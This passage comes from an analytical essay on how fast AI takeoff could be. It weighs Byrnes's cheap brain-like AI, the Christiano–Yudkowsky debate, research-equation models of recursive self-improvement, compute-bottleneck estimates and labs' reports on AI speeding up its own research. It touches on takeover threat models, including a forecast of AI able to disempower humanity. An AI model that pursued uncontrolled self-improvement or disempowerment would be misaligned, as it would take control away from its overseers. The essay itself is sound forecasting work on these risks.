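or 23 days. That is close to the couple of weeks he expects. At $3 an hour per chip, the run would cost about $17,000. Real chips rarely reach full speed, so the bill might be two or three times higher, but a great many people could still pay it. Byrnes thinks that once the method is known, tens of thousands of groups around the world could train a superintelligence.

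He also expects the research to be cheap. He thinks that once the new kind of AI does anything impressive, making it superintelligent will take 0 to 30 person-years of work. By his reading, people and AIs in *AI 2027* do millions of person-years of research to make the same progress. Even at $1 million per person-year, 30 person-years would cost $30 million, which Anthropic spends in about four hours.

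These figures cover only the last stage. Byrnes thinks getting the new approach to do anything impressive will be hard, and he notes that people have spent decades and billions of dollars trying to understand the brain's algorithm. His claim is therefore compatible with a long and expensive search, provided the final steps are quick.

He attributes the short last stage to how the two kinds of AI learn. Language models became useful early because they imitate human writing, which quickly gives them much of what people already know. A brain-like AI would have to learn from scratch, as AlphaZero did by playing against itself. Until it could use language and do intellectual work that language models can't, few people would pay attention to it. By that point, he argues, it would have overcome every obstacle to further progress. Its developers could then give it more neurons, run it faster and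 make copies that share what they learn.

Byrnes thinks AI will go from "seemingly irrelevant" to superintelligence in two years at most, and he doesn't rule out this happening in a single training run. He partly disagrees with Yudkowsky in that he doesn't think this requires recursive self-improvement. Byrnes expects that by the time an AI is excellent at AI research, it will be excellent at everything else too, so self-improvement would only shorten a takeoff that was already nearly over.

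The new AI might earn no money before takeoff. Its developers wouldn't need revenue to buy chips, and their engineers' time would be better spent improving the system than selling it. Byrnes therefore expects superintelligence to arrive in a world much like the present one, with no four-year doubling of world output beforehand.

He said in 2025 that this would probably happen between 2030 and 2050, but that nobody really knows. He pointed out that researchers went from the first large language models to GPT-4 in only five years, while also having to build huge data centres and train a large workforce.

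### Why somebody might find it gradually

The obvious objection is that somebody would already have found such a valuable approach. Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rare in technologies with very high profit potential. His exceptions are Bitcoin, wheels on suitcases, a baseball bat with a new shape that players took up in 2025 and, arguably, nuclear chain reactions. Wheeled suitcases show that people can overlook a simple idea for decades, but nobody was spending billions of dollars a year to improve luggage, as companies now are to improve AI.

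A commenter who appears to be Ryan Greenblatt raised a different problem in the discussion of *Foom & Doom 1*. Even if the new approach exists, people will probably find an incomplete version first. They could get useful results sooner by combining it with language models or having it imitate human work. The first good version would probably also need far more computing power than the best one. The commenter expected somebody to use a much larger cluster of chips to train a system that could do big parts of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card.

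A simple core doesn't guarantee quick progress either. The commenter thought a 30-page guide could explain most of how modern language models work, yet those models took many years of research to develop. Even AlphaZero, Byrnes's own comparison, needed perhaps 30 to 300 times as much computing to go from skilled human to strongly superhuman play.

Byrnes replies that progress would be gradual only if something held the new AI below superintelligence for years while still letting it do impressive work, and he can't see what that would be. The commenter suggests inefficiency, since an early version might need 1,000 times more computing than a brain does, and closing that gap could take a long time. Byrnes expects researchers to close it quickly, with help from some 100,000 papers that describe the brain in detail. In a note added in July 2026, he argued that efficiency gains in language models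 accumulate slowly because they depend on data and computing, and that this slow pace wouldn't carry over to brain-like AI.

Their underlying disagreement is about whether a partly correct version of the brain's algorithm would work badly or hardly work at all. Nobody has built any version of the algorithm, so there is no direct evidence.

The buildout makes an early warning more likely, because if an early version needs 1,000 times the computing power of the final one, companies that already own vast numbers of chips can run it years before anyone else can. It also means plenty of hardware will be ready to exploit a large improvement when somebody finds one. The commenter thought more computing power and more AI research both made a large jump more plausible.

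The same commenter gave some rough probabilities in mid-2025:

- There was about a 3% chance that a small team with less computing than 32 H100s would take a system from unimpressive to superintelligent in under two weeks, before a better-funded group had built powerful AI.
- There was about a 10% chance of a sudden algorithmic jump worth at least two years of normal progress before AI could do all AI research. The chance rose to about 20% for any time before vastly superhuman AI.
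- If AI matched people before 2035, there was about a 65% chance that it would basically be a scaled-up language model. The chance that superintelligence would be one was much lower, perhaps 30%.

The 3% estimate covers only a small part of what Byrnes predicts, since he allows up to two years for the jump. The commenter also called this estimate unstable and said deferring to people who took the scenario more seriously would raise it a little. The 10% estimate covers jumps much smaller than the one Byrnes expects, but it is still high for someone who mostly expects smooth progress. The commenter also thought people in AI safety tended to underrate the possibility.

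Judging by the third estimate, Byrnes and the commenter agree on more than it first appears. Both think superintelligence will probably need something beyond larger language models. The commenter expects language models to take over much of AI research first, after which they might discover the new approach themselves. Byrnes thinks they will remain research tools. He also says he isn't sure he would care if they did find it, because he is mainly worried about what happens afterwards. But whether they find it matters a great deal for the argument about investment, because a lab whose own models discovered the approach would have the chips to exploit it at once, and the jump would happen inside the funded industry after all.

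### Sudden jumps in other technologies

How often has a technology suddenly moved far beyond its earlier trend? AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), last updated substantially in 2020, is the most thorough attempt to find out. Its researchers collected suspected cases, found historical data for 38 trends in about 21 areas and calculated the size of each jump in years:

*size of jump = (new value − last value) ÷ earlier yearly progress − years since the last value*

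Suppose a measure stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by 2 a year. If it is now at 800, it has made 100 years of progress in 5, a jump of 95 years. The researchers called a jump large if it was at least 100 years, and robust if it stood out clearly from a well-defined earlier trend.

They found 88 jumps of ten years or more, caused by 63 events. Only ten events caused a jump that was both large and robust. Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, had at least one such jump. The rate for technology in general is probably lower, because the researchers looked for trends that seemed likely to jump. A separate survey, *a prior for technological discontinuities*, covered 50 technologies and found big jumps in 12. It estimated that about four of the 50, or 8%, would meet AI Impacts' stricter standard.

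The table lists the ten events, with the circumstances mostly as Grace describes them.

| Event | What jumped | Years ahead of trend | Circumstances |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | Over 1,000 | Royal monument |
| *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of ships | About 400 | One engineer's commercial project, which lost money |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of short messages | 2,085 | Private venture after several failures |
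| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of short messages | 1,335 | Private venture, delayed by lack of support |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude | 227 | Wartime weapon |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing | 351 | Newspaper prize, won in a modified bomber |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of span | Over 100 | Major public work |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power per weight | About 7,000 | Manhattan Project |
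| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of military delivery | About 500 | Soviet state programme |
| High-temperature superconductor, 1987 | Working temperature | 140 | Laboratory research |

Heavy spending doesn't prevent jumps. Four of the ten came out of military programmes or used military equipment, in fields where governments had spent enormous sums. But those jumps were expensive, and Byrnes predicts a cheap one. The closest match is the superconductor. Physicists had thought the leading theory ruled out superconductors that worked above about 30 kelvin (degrees above absolute zero). Even here a weaker version came first, a new kind of material found in 1986 that worked at about that temperature. Only a year later, a related material worked above 90 kelvin.

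The Atlantic crossings give Yudkowsky better support. Ships had held the speed records for carrying messages and passengers across the ocean, but improving ships would never have produced a telegraph or an aeroplane. An investor who studied only ships would have been surprised both times. Grace attributes the aeroplane's jump to a range threshold. Aeroplanes had been getting faster for years, but their speed couldn't count towards the Atlantic record until they could fly across. In 1919 they crossed at about four times the speed of the fastest liner. Here Christiano's newcomer overtakes the leader by a wide margin, because nobody could use it for the job while it was only slightly worse.

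Byrnes expects something similar, an AI that nobody can use for serious intellectual work until it is nearly superhuman. But he expects far less warning than there was for the aeroplane or the missile. The aeroplane's progress was visible long before 1919, and Grace thinks someone watching rockets could have predicted the missile's jump.

Some of AI Impacts' other findings are better for the slow-takeoff side. Jumps were concentrated in features that are useful but aren't the main purpose of a technology, such as the size of a ship. The 16 trends in product features had 73 jumps of at least ten years, 32 of which were large. Six trends that came closer to measuring how well a product did its job had only two jumps, neither large. Nuclear weapons, for example, were thousands of years ahead of the trend in explosive power per weight but not clearly any cheaper for the same power. Slow-takeoff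 writers would expect this pattern if people make steadier progress on the things they care about. The sample is small, though, and Grace lists the effect of effort as an open question.

The study also included two measures of AI, chess ratings and image recognition, and neither jumped by as much as ten years' worth of progress. Christiano estimates that AlphaGo Zero's lead in Go would have barely reached that threshold.

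### The Riemann hypothesis and the limits of language models

Byrnes had another answer to the objection that someone would already have found the core of intelligence. He pointed to the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Anyone who proved it would win $1 million and lasting fame, but it was still unproved in 2025. He didn't accept that billions of dollars would surely have produced a proof, or that a proof so hard to find had to be complicated.

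On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof he had found with Claude. It is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets computers check mathematical arguments. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that independent mathematicians confirmed the proof the next day with several checking programs. Alpöge also tried to produce a version for human readers, but it had passed 250,000 pages and still wasn't readable, according to Romero (2026) in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*.

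Byrnes's example now supports his critics' case more than his own. Mathematicians failed to prove the hypothesis for 167 years, and then someone proved it with a tool from a very heavily funded industry. The only known proof is also extremely complicated, though a short one may exist. His narrower point still holds, because a proof existed all along even though the prize and the fame hadn't been enough to get it found. The fact that nobody has found a core of intelligence is similarly weak evidence that there isn't one.

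The result is a more serious problem for what he wrote about language models. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he said that learning by imitation gives them a natural ceiling at existing human knowledge, and that it was unclear how to make them much better beyond that. No person had written down a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so the ceiling is higher than he said. By October, AI had already proved a weaker statement, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. Human experts have since worked through that proof and understood it, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), so not all of these results are beyond human understanding.

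The evidence is mixed on Byrnes's prediction that language models would remain productivity aids, in the same category as search engines and programming tools. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports Alpöge's account that he guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and that Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Search engines don't make suggestions like that, but a mathematician still chose the direction, so this proof doesn't show that a language model can run a research project alone.

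Mathematics also suits these systems unusually well, because a computer can check every step and a model can learn immediately which attempts failed. Byrnes predicts that language models will never, for example, write a business plan, found a company and bring it to $1 billion a year in revenue without human help. A founder may wait years to find out whether a decision was right, so the proofs are only weak evidence about that prediction.

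They do make it more likely that language models could help find the new approach. If one training run costs around $17,000, as Byrnes estimates, a frontier lab could have its AI agents test several thousand candidate algorithms for less than Anthropic spends in a day. Cheap experiments help a rich lab at least as much as a small team. The small team would need a better idea of where to look, and would need to keep it secret.

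*My AGI safety research* (Byrnes, 2026), published two weeks after the Riemann proof, restates the view Byrnes has held since 2019 that the cortex runs a different and more powerful learning algorithm than language models do. The proof does not contradict this view, because he never based it on language models being bad at mathematics. But in 2025 he wrote that people would find out "quite soon" whether language models could become superintelligent. If language models take over most AI research before anyone finds the cortex's algorithm, it will no longer matter much how cheaply a small team could have built it.

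## The reply that self-improvement produces the jump whatever is spent

Many fast-takeoff writers expect recursive self-improvement, the loop in which better AI does better AI research, to produce a sharp jump by itself, however well funded the industry is. On this view, past spending affects when the loop starts but can't make the jump less sharp.

This reply has a standard mathematical model, which economists developed to explain ordinary technological progress and AI forecasters later adapted. The model shows fairly precisely what would have to be true for spending not to matter.

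### The research equation

In 1995, the economist Charles Jones proposed an equation for how research effort turns into better technology. The philosopher Toby Ord applies it to AI in Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026):

rate of improvement in *A* = δ · *L*^λ · *A*^(1−β)

- *A* is the AI's efficiency, meaning how much research work it does with a given amount of computing power.
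- *L* is the amount of research labour.
- δ (delta) is the productivity of each researcher.
- λ (lambda) measures how well researchers work in parallel, and is at most 1. If λ is 0.5, twice as many researchers make progress only about 1.4 times as fast, because they duplicate some of each other's work.
- β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.3 and the number of researchers stays the same, each doubling of *A* lowers its percentage growth rate by 19%.

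With a fixed human workforce, percentage growth therefore slows down over time. AI changes this because better AI is also more labour. If AIs do all the research, the amount of labour is the computing power that runs them, *C*, multiplied by their efficiency, so *L* = *C* · *A*. Putting this into the equation gives

rate of improvement in *A* = δ · *C*^λ · *A*^*r*, where *r* = 1 + λ − β.

Spending affects only *C*, which sets how fast progress is at any given level of *A*. The shape of the curve depends on *r*, which spending does not change. If λ is 0.5 and β is 0.3, then *r* is 1.2. Each doubling of *A* doubles the labour, which multiplies the growth rate by 1.41, while the growing difficulty of finding new ideas multiplies it by 0.81. The growth rate therefore rises by 15% with every doubling, and progress keeps accelerating. If β is 0.7 instead, *r* is 0.8, and the growth rate falls by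 13% with every doubling.

The model describes an explosion in the amount of AI labour, which isn't quite an explosion in intelligence. Ord points out that AIs could also work on making themselves smarter, so he suggests treating the model as something of a lower bound. But he doubts that unlimited computing would make current systems good at everything, particularly work whose quality a program can't easily check.

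### What doubling the computing power does

Suppose *A* starts at 1 and δ · *C*^λ, the constant in front of *A*^*r*, is 1 per year. With *r* at 1.2, the solution is

*A* = 1 ÷ (1 − 0.2*t*)^5,

where *t* is the time in years. After five years the bottom of the fraction reaches zero and the curve goes vertical. Mathematicians call this a singularity. Hardly anyone thinks a real AI would become infinitely efficient, but the curve could be a good description until some physical limit took over.

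When λ is 0.5, doubling *C* multiplies the constant by 1.41 and brings the vertical point forward to about 3.5 years. The table shows *A* with the original and doubled computing power.

| Years | *r* = 1.2 | *r* = 1.2, twice the computing | *r* = 0.8 | *r* = 0.8, twice the computing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3.1 | 5.3 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| 2 | 13 | 65 | 5.4 | 9.4 |
| 3 | 98 | 12,500 | 10 | 22 |
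| 4 | 3,100 | already vertical | 19 | 44 |
| 5 | vertical | already vertical | 32 | 82 |

Extra spending does not flatten the curve when *r* is 1.2. *A* follows the same path 1.4 times as fast, so it goes from 10 to 1,000 in 1.3 years instead of 1.9. When *r* is 0.8, the curve never becomes vertical at any level of spending.

Fast-takeoff writers can also use the model to answer the argument that a crowded field uses up the easy improvements. The equation already includes this effect as β. Early spending moves the industry to a higher *A*, where ideas are harder to find but each chip does more research. As long as λ is larger than β, the extra labour outweighs the added difficulty, and AI that starts from a higher level grows faster.

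However, this holds only if λ and β stay the same. If the remaining ideas suddenly became much harder to find, *r* could fall below 1 partway through and the explosion would fizzle out.

### Neutrons and mediocre self-improvement

In a 2018 essay, Christiano answered the self-improvement argument by saying that AI will be mediocre at improving itself before it is great at it. Yudkowsky replied in 2021 that simple models of self-improvement don't behave like that. He compared them to a nuclear chain reaction, in which a neutron multiplication factor of 0.999 is hugely different from one of 1.001.

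The multiplication factor is the average number of neutrons that each neutron produces in the next generation. Starting from 1,000 neutrons, a factor of 0.999 leaves essentially none after 10,000 generations, while a factor of 1.001 gives about 22 million. A reactor designer who had seen only the first case might conclude that the design was harmless, even though the factor in the second case is just 0.2% higher.

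The comparison works less well for the research equation. With *r* at 1.001, the curve in the example goes vertical, but only after 1,000 years. After five years *A* is about 150, compared with 147 if *r* is 0.999. A small difference around the threshold therefore has almost no effect during the period people are arguing about, although its long-run effect is enormous. In a reactor, a small difference matters quickly because neutron generations are extremely short, so the comparison also depends on how fast AI can go through its own generations.

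Christiano's point is easier to see if people and AIs share the research, so that labour is *L* = *H* + *C* · *A*, where *H* is human labour. The table again uses λ = 0.5 and β = 0.3. Its last column gives the exponent on *A* that best describes progress at that moment, which replaces *r*.

| AI labour compared with human labour | AI's share of all labour | Speed of research compared with humans alone | Exponent on *A* |
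| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One tenth | 9% | 1.05 times | 0.75 |
| Equal | 50% | 1.4 times | 0.95 |
| 1.5 times | 60% | 1.6 times | 1.00 |
| 10 times | 91% | 3.3 times | 1.15 |
| 100 times | 99% | 10 times | 1.20 |

There is a threshold, as Yudkowsky said. Growth starts to feed on itself when AI's share of the labour passes β/λ, which is 60% here. But at that point research is only 1.6 times as fast as it would be with humans alone, so nothing dramatic happens immediately.

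Getting there from the first row takes a fifteenfold rise in *A*. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill of Epoch AI estimate in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that the efficiency of training language models has grown about threefold a year. If *A* grew at that rate while chips and staff stayed constant, AI would be a mediocre self-improver for about two and a half years.

Yudkowsky expected this period to be far shorter. People took about 10,000 years to go from being mediocre at improving their own thinking to being barely able to build AI, which he considered very short compared with the evolution that came before. For AI, he thought the equivalent period might be a month, or possibly an hour. He complained that Christiano used "before" to mean five years without saying so, when it could mean five days.

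Christiano answered that AI should overtake human researchers at improving AI at about the time it can do the work as fast as they can. If people's efforts make AI twice as good in a year, AI's own contribution becomes larger than theirs when it can also double its abilities in roughly a year. He saw no reason for that contribution to stay negligible until AI could double its abilities in ten seconds.

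He also expected the later stages to be quick. He guessed that the first doubling of AI's usefulness would take a year and each later one half as long as the last, which would fit all of them into two years. The curve in his forecast therefore also becomes vertical. He and Yudkowsky disagree about what happens before it gets steep.

Adding human and AI labour together probably makes the change look too smooth. If AI instantly did 90% of the work on every project but people still had to do the rest, research could go at most ten times as fast. Automating 99% would allow a hundredfold speed-up, and automating the last 1% would remove the limit. Christiano argued in his essay that by the time people leave a process, they will be contributing only modestly to it. When Yudkowsky asked about a human gatekeeper who held everything up, Christiano accepted that his forecast would be wrong in that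 case.

### Whether AI researchers would run out of chips

AI research needs chips for experiments as well as labour, but the argument so far assumes that labour is enough. A million automated researchers can't learn whether a training method works if they have no chips to test it on. If experiments are the limiting factor, the pace of research depends on the number of chips, and spending matters again.

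Tom Davidson, who has worked on takeoff models for several years, examined this objection in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He used a formula that economists apply to labour and machinery in factories:

speed of progress = [½ · *K*^ρ + ½ · *L*^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here *K* is computing power for experiments, *L* is research labour, and ρ (rho) measures how easily one can replace the other. If ρ is negative, research needs both, and adding labour cannot raise its speed above a ceiling, which is 2^(−1/ρ) when *K* is fixed at 1. The table shows how many times faster than today research would go as AI labour grows and the number of chips stays the same.

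| Labour compared with today | ρ = −0.4 | ρ = −0.2 | ρ = 0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 times | 3.9 | 6 | 10 |
| 1,000 times | 4.9 | 10 | 32 |
| 100,000 times | 5.5 | 20 | 316 |
| Unlimited | 5.7 | 32 | Unlimited |

Epoch AI had used the first value, −0.4, which comes from a study of American manufacturing. Epoch concluded that an explosion driven by software alone would end before AI became ten times more efficient, though it acknowledged that nobody had a good estimate of ρ for AI research. Davidson calculates that at this value, even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up progress only about sixfold. The 50-fold speed-up in *AI 2027* exceeds the limit even if ρ is −0.2.

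Davidson thinks the true value is probably between −0.2 and 0. Economists' estimates run from about −1.2 to −0.15, but they mostly come from cases where the ratio of labour to machinery changed about twofold, whereas automated research could change it many thousandfold. They also measure the effect of a factory hiring more workers, not of workers becoming much smarter or thinking faster. Over longer periods, companies learn to make better use of whichever input is plentiful, and fast-thinking AIs might reorganise research in this way within days.

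Davidson also argues that experiments need less compute as algorithms improve. When algorithms become twice as efficient, a lab can run twice as many experiments at a given level of AI capability on the same chips. A sceptic can reply that only experiments close in size to the largest models count, and that their number is fixed. But Davidson points out that the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of chips, so the number of such experiments fell over the past decade. If they were the limiting factor, algorithmic progress should have slowed.

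This is a good argument against a very strict limit, but weaker evidence about what would happen if labour grew a thousandfold while the supply of chips stayed fixed, which no lab has experienced. Davidson himself puts only a 10–40% chance on a software explosion, which he defines as AI's effective computing power growing at least 100,000-fold within a year without more hardware. He says a ρ of −0.2 would make little difference in the early stages, but in the table it already cuts the speed-up from 32 to 10 with 1,000 times as much labour.

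A commenter on the Alignment Forum version of *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* added that the ratio of labour to computing power in AI has changed by orders of magnitude, so if the formula were right, one of the two should have become a severe bottleneck by now. Davidson found this persuasive against the simplest version of the formula, but less so against a version that counts only experiments close to the largest size.

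Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure directly how easily computing power can replace researchers, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. The result depended on how they measured computing. Computing power got much cheaper compared with researchers' wages. If labs badly needed both, they should have spent a growing share of their budgets on people. They didn't, which suggests that computing can replace labour fairly easily. But an experiment at the scale of the best models of the time became more expensive, and when Whitfill and Wu counted those experiments instead of raw computing power, they found that research needs both.

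Ho and Whitfill's estimates also depend on the method. Using the number of published papers to measure research effort, they found that λ/β was probably above 1 for language models, computer vision and reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), but with very wide uncertainty. This ratio is above 1 in exactly the cases where *r* is. Their second method used OpenAI's own inputs from 2022 to 2025, with each growth rate in logarithmic units, so that 1.1 means roughly threefold a year:

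- The efficiency of AI software grew at a rate of 1.1.
- Computing power for research grew at 1.3, and staff at 0.85.
- Computing accounted for about 67% of the research budget, which they take as its importance relative to labour.

Combined research input then grew at 0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85, or about 1.15. Dividing 1.1 by 1.15 gives a λ/β of about 0.96, just below the threshold.

These estimates don't allow for a shortage of chips. If AI multiplies the labour but computing power stays fixed, only the one third of research input that comes from labour grows. Ho and Whitfill therefore divide their estimates by three, which puts them all below 1. The same adjustment to the worked example lowers *r* from 1.2 to 0.87, and *A* reaches about 46 after five years instead of becoming infinite.

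This calculation uses a ρ of 0, the most favourable value in Davidson's range. It shows that the loop can fail to explode even with no ceiling on the speed of research. If ρ is negative, the loop eventually stops reinforcing itself whatever λ/β is, because more labour adds almost nothing.

Josephson, in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, adds a reason to expect a shortage. His team at the University of Chicago found that the algorithms that help most at large scale are roughly those that need the most computing to find and test. If that holds for future discoveries, automated researchers can't get around the limit just by running many small experiments.

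To help settle the dispute, Ho and Whitfill suggest giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and measuring how much software progress each group makes. They also want to test how well small-scale discoveries carry over to large models, although the most informative tests would need enough computing power to train a leading model.

### How long each cycle takes

Even with plenty of chips, an AI can't benefit from a better design until somebody builds it. The research equation ignores this delay and treats improvement as continuous. Ord's main contribution is to include the delay. He calls the time for one cycle of self-improvement the generation time, as biologists do for populations and physicists for chain reactions.

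He shows that a curve can go vertical only if infinitely many cycles fit into a finite period, so the cycles must shrink towards zero fairly quickly. Cycles of a half, a quarter, an eighth of a year and so on add up to one year. Cycles of a half, a third, a quarter of a year and so on also get shorter, but their total grows without limit, so the curve never goes vertical. The improvements must also add up to an unlimited amount, but they don't need to get bigger from one cycle to the next.

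If the AI in the worked example can be replaced only every six months, growth still accelerates, but *A* is finite at every date. With *r* still at 1.2, *A* is about 370 after five years, when the continuous curve goes vertical, and about 2,900 a year later.

A 1985 model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff satisfies Ord's condition. Solomonoff imagined AI researchers running on chips whose speed doubled every two years. After the first doubling, the researchers think twice as fast and need only one year for the next, then six months, and so on, so their speed becomes infinite after four years. The model works only if chip factories keep pace with the researchers, and Ord thinks new generations of chips would take too long.

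Some cycles take only seconds, as when an AI rewrites the software tools around it, but Ord expects those gains to run out quickly if the model itself stays the same. Improving the main training process takes months, and replacing today's most advanced chipmaking machines could take decades. He thinks self-improvement could shorten any of these cycles substantially before they reach some minimum length.

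He finds it plausible that an explosion would then go through several phases. Human research first produces steady exponential growth. As AI takes over the research, the cycles get shorter and growth accelerates. Once the cycles can't get any shorter, growth settles into a much faster exponential, which eventually levels off.

Ord's result gives slow-takeoff writers little support, because it rules out the most extreme version of self-improvement but not the version that most current forecasters have in mind. Forethought notes that simply running the human trajectory ten times faster would produce a decade of progress every year. That would be a sharp jump by any ordinary standard, even though the curve would never become vertical.

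It also makes the start of an explosion harder to recognise. Suppose the monthly growth of some measure of AI rises from 10% to 20% and then to 30%. Under Jones's equation, this looks like the approach to a vertical asymptote, but *A* could grow at an ever-increasing rate without reaching one. Ord suggests that labs report how long their cycles take, because growth rates alone can't show which is happening.

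### Published estimates of takeoff length

Forecasters have combined these effects in computer models, with estimates ranging from months to more than a decade. Davidson built one of the most detailed models in 2023 for Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder. It estimates the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of the economy's mental work and AI that could automate all of it. His best guess was that closing this gap requires 10,000 times more effective computing power, which counts both more chips and better algorithms.

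A simple version of Davidson's model, in which nobody used AI to speed up AI research, put takeoff at 8 years. Adding more realistic obstacles to research and investment raised this to 12 years, and letting AI help with the research brought it down to 5. When Davidson ran the model many times with uncertain inputs, the median was about 3 years, with a 10% chance of less than 0.8 years and a 10% chance of more than 12.5. He expected going from AI that could do all mental work to superintelligence to take less than a year.

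In Davidson's *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023), takeoffs of less than a year depend heavily on companies suddenly using a much larger share of the world's chips for their biggest training run. Companies can do that only if the share starts out small, so the buildout makes this kind of fast takeoff less likely.

Davidson also gave about a 15% chance that AI would become able to disempower humanity before it had an economic impact of $3 trillion a year. He thought companies might be slow to adopt AI, or that labs might concentrate on improving it instead of selling it.

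His later work looks only at software. Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* argues that progress could keep accelerating after AI automates AI research, even without new hardware. Forethought's follow-up, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, also holds computing power constant. It gives about a 60% chance of fitting more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance of fitting in more than ten. Davidson has acknowledged that several inputs involve a fair amount of guesswork, especially the limits on how efficient AI can become.

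The AI Futures Project also expects a fast takeoff. In *AI 2027*, going from fully automated coding to superintelligence takes about a year. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, said in *50* (2026), an episode of the podcast AXRP, that the group's takeoff model helped them decide how far apart to place the milestones. But he said that rewriting the story with a takeoff twice as fast or slow would have been a lot of work, so they mostly used the model to explain reasoning they had already done. The scenario and the model therefore don't independently confirm each other.

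The group's *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), published in August, slowed its forecast somewhat. The earlier model let AI benefit from new algorithms immediately. The new one simulates the leading lab's training runs, so the lab has to train an AI with the new algorithms before it benefits from them. This makes very fast takeoffs less likely. The group says it had overlooked this delay, a practical form of Ord's generation time, until recently.

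Lifland and his co-author Brendan Halstead then adjusted the results by hand. Lifland shortened takeoff, mainly because the model leaves out AI's help with designing and making chips and with the wider economy. Halstead set limits on the time between fully automated coding and AI that matches top experts at virtually everything. He gave each simulated takeoff a randomly chosen maximum of two, five or ten years, or no maximum, to allow for faster chip production. In a quarter of the runs he also set a minimum of six months, in case research contains slow steps that the model misses. He thought takeoffs of more than five years would be quite unlikely with automated hardware research.

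All these forecasts assume that AI develops as fast as is technically possible, with no government or company deliberately slowing it down.

Models like this can be very sensitive to a single assumption. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) counted 33 parameters in the AI Futures Project's earlier model and used 8 in its own. Changing one of the 33 could move the predicted date of fully automated coding from 2028 to 2049. The August update relies less on that parameter. But nobody has yet seen AI take over AI research from start to finish, so the takeoff forecasts still depend heavily on judgement.

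### When spending smooths the curve

If λ is larger than β and chips for experiments aren't a serious limit, the reply is right, and more money brings the jump forward and makes it steeper. But money spent on people has a slightly different effect from money spent on chips, which are most of what the buildout buys. In the example where people and AIs share the work, the loop takes over when *A* reaches 1.5 × *H*/*C*. Doubling the human staff therefore doubles the efficiency AI has to reach, while doubling the computing power halves it.

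If *r* is below 1, the pace of progress depends on spending. Once AIs do nearly all the research, the logarithmic growth rate of *A* settles at λ/(1 − *r*) times that of computing power. With λ at 0.5 and *r* at 0.8, the ratio is 2.5, so *A* grows 5.7-fold a year if computing power doubles every year. Progress then stays steady as long as the buildout continues at a steady rate, and slows if investors cut back. A sudden tenfold increase in spending could still cause a jump, but the industry has little room left to increase spending that much.

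The cases in between are probably the most realistic. If ρ is around −0.2, automated researchers can make progress ten or more times faster before the shortage of chips becomes severe, which is enough for a decade of normal progress in a year. The maximum speed rises in proportion to the number of chips, so in these cases the buildout would make the jump larger.

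## Whether AI research is speeding up, and whether gradually

Every takeoff forecast depends on an assumption about how much AI already helps with AI research. Forecasters had to guess at this for years, but in 2026 the leading labs began publishing figures on their own work. People can now check at least some of Christiano's and Yudkowsky's predictions without waiting for a takeoff.

### What each side expected

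In his 2021 exchange with Yudkowsky, Christiano expected AI to take over AI research gradually, with each doubling of the field's speed taking less time than the last. Yudkowsky asked whether it would count as a doubling if an AI helped lay out a new chip and researchers using that chip finished a paper in one month instead of two. Christiano answered that only the speed of the entire field counted, including delays from any remaining bottlenecks.

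Yudkowsky's prediction is less clear. When Christiano mentioned AI doing all AI research, Yudkowsky replied that it sounded like "something that happens after the end of the world", but he didn't want to be definite before he understood what Christiano's phrase meant. They came closer to a testable disagreement a few minutes later, when Yudkowsky said he would not be surprised if somebody built a powerful prototype before AI had automated large parts of AI research, either because earlier versions weren't useful for that research or because big companies hadn't adopted them.

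He also doubted that anyone could measure the speed of AI progress, and asked what the vertical axis of the graph would be. Christiano suggested tracking how quickly the computing power needed for a given task falls, or how quickly results improve at constant spending. The second measure would be ideal for this dispute, but no leading lab has kept its spending constant.

On Christiano's view, the speed-up in AI research would therefore grow each year while people still do much of the work. On Yudkowsky's view, AI might help somewhat in those years, but the large speed-up would come suddenly at the end.

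### Google DeepMind's report and its chief's interview

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) gives the most direct answer from a lab. Google found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" in AI research, although AI was automating some parts of the work, with people still involved.

Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company's internal index of AI capability had risen at a steady rate. Gemini 4 Argon scored above that trend, and Google attributed this to more computing power and organisational investment.

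The 88% figure helps explain how AI can write most of the code without speeding up research much. If every change took the same amount of human time, removing people from 12% of them would let the same staff make only about 14% more changes. The real gain could be larger, because writing one comment on a change counts as much as rewriting it.

In November, however, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told the Financial Times that recursive self-improvement was a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* that Kavukcuoglu also credited it for the lab's faster launches, though he didn't claim that the process runs without people.

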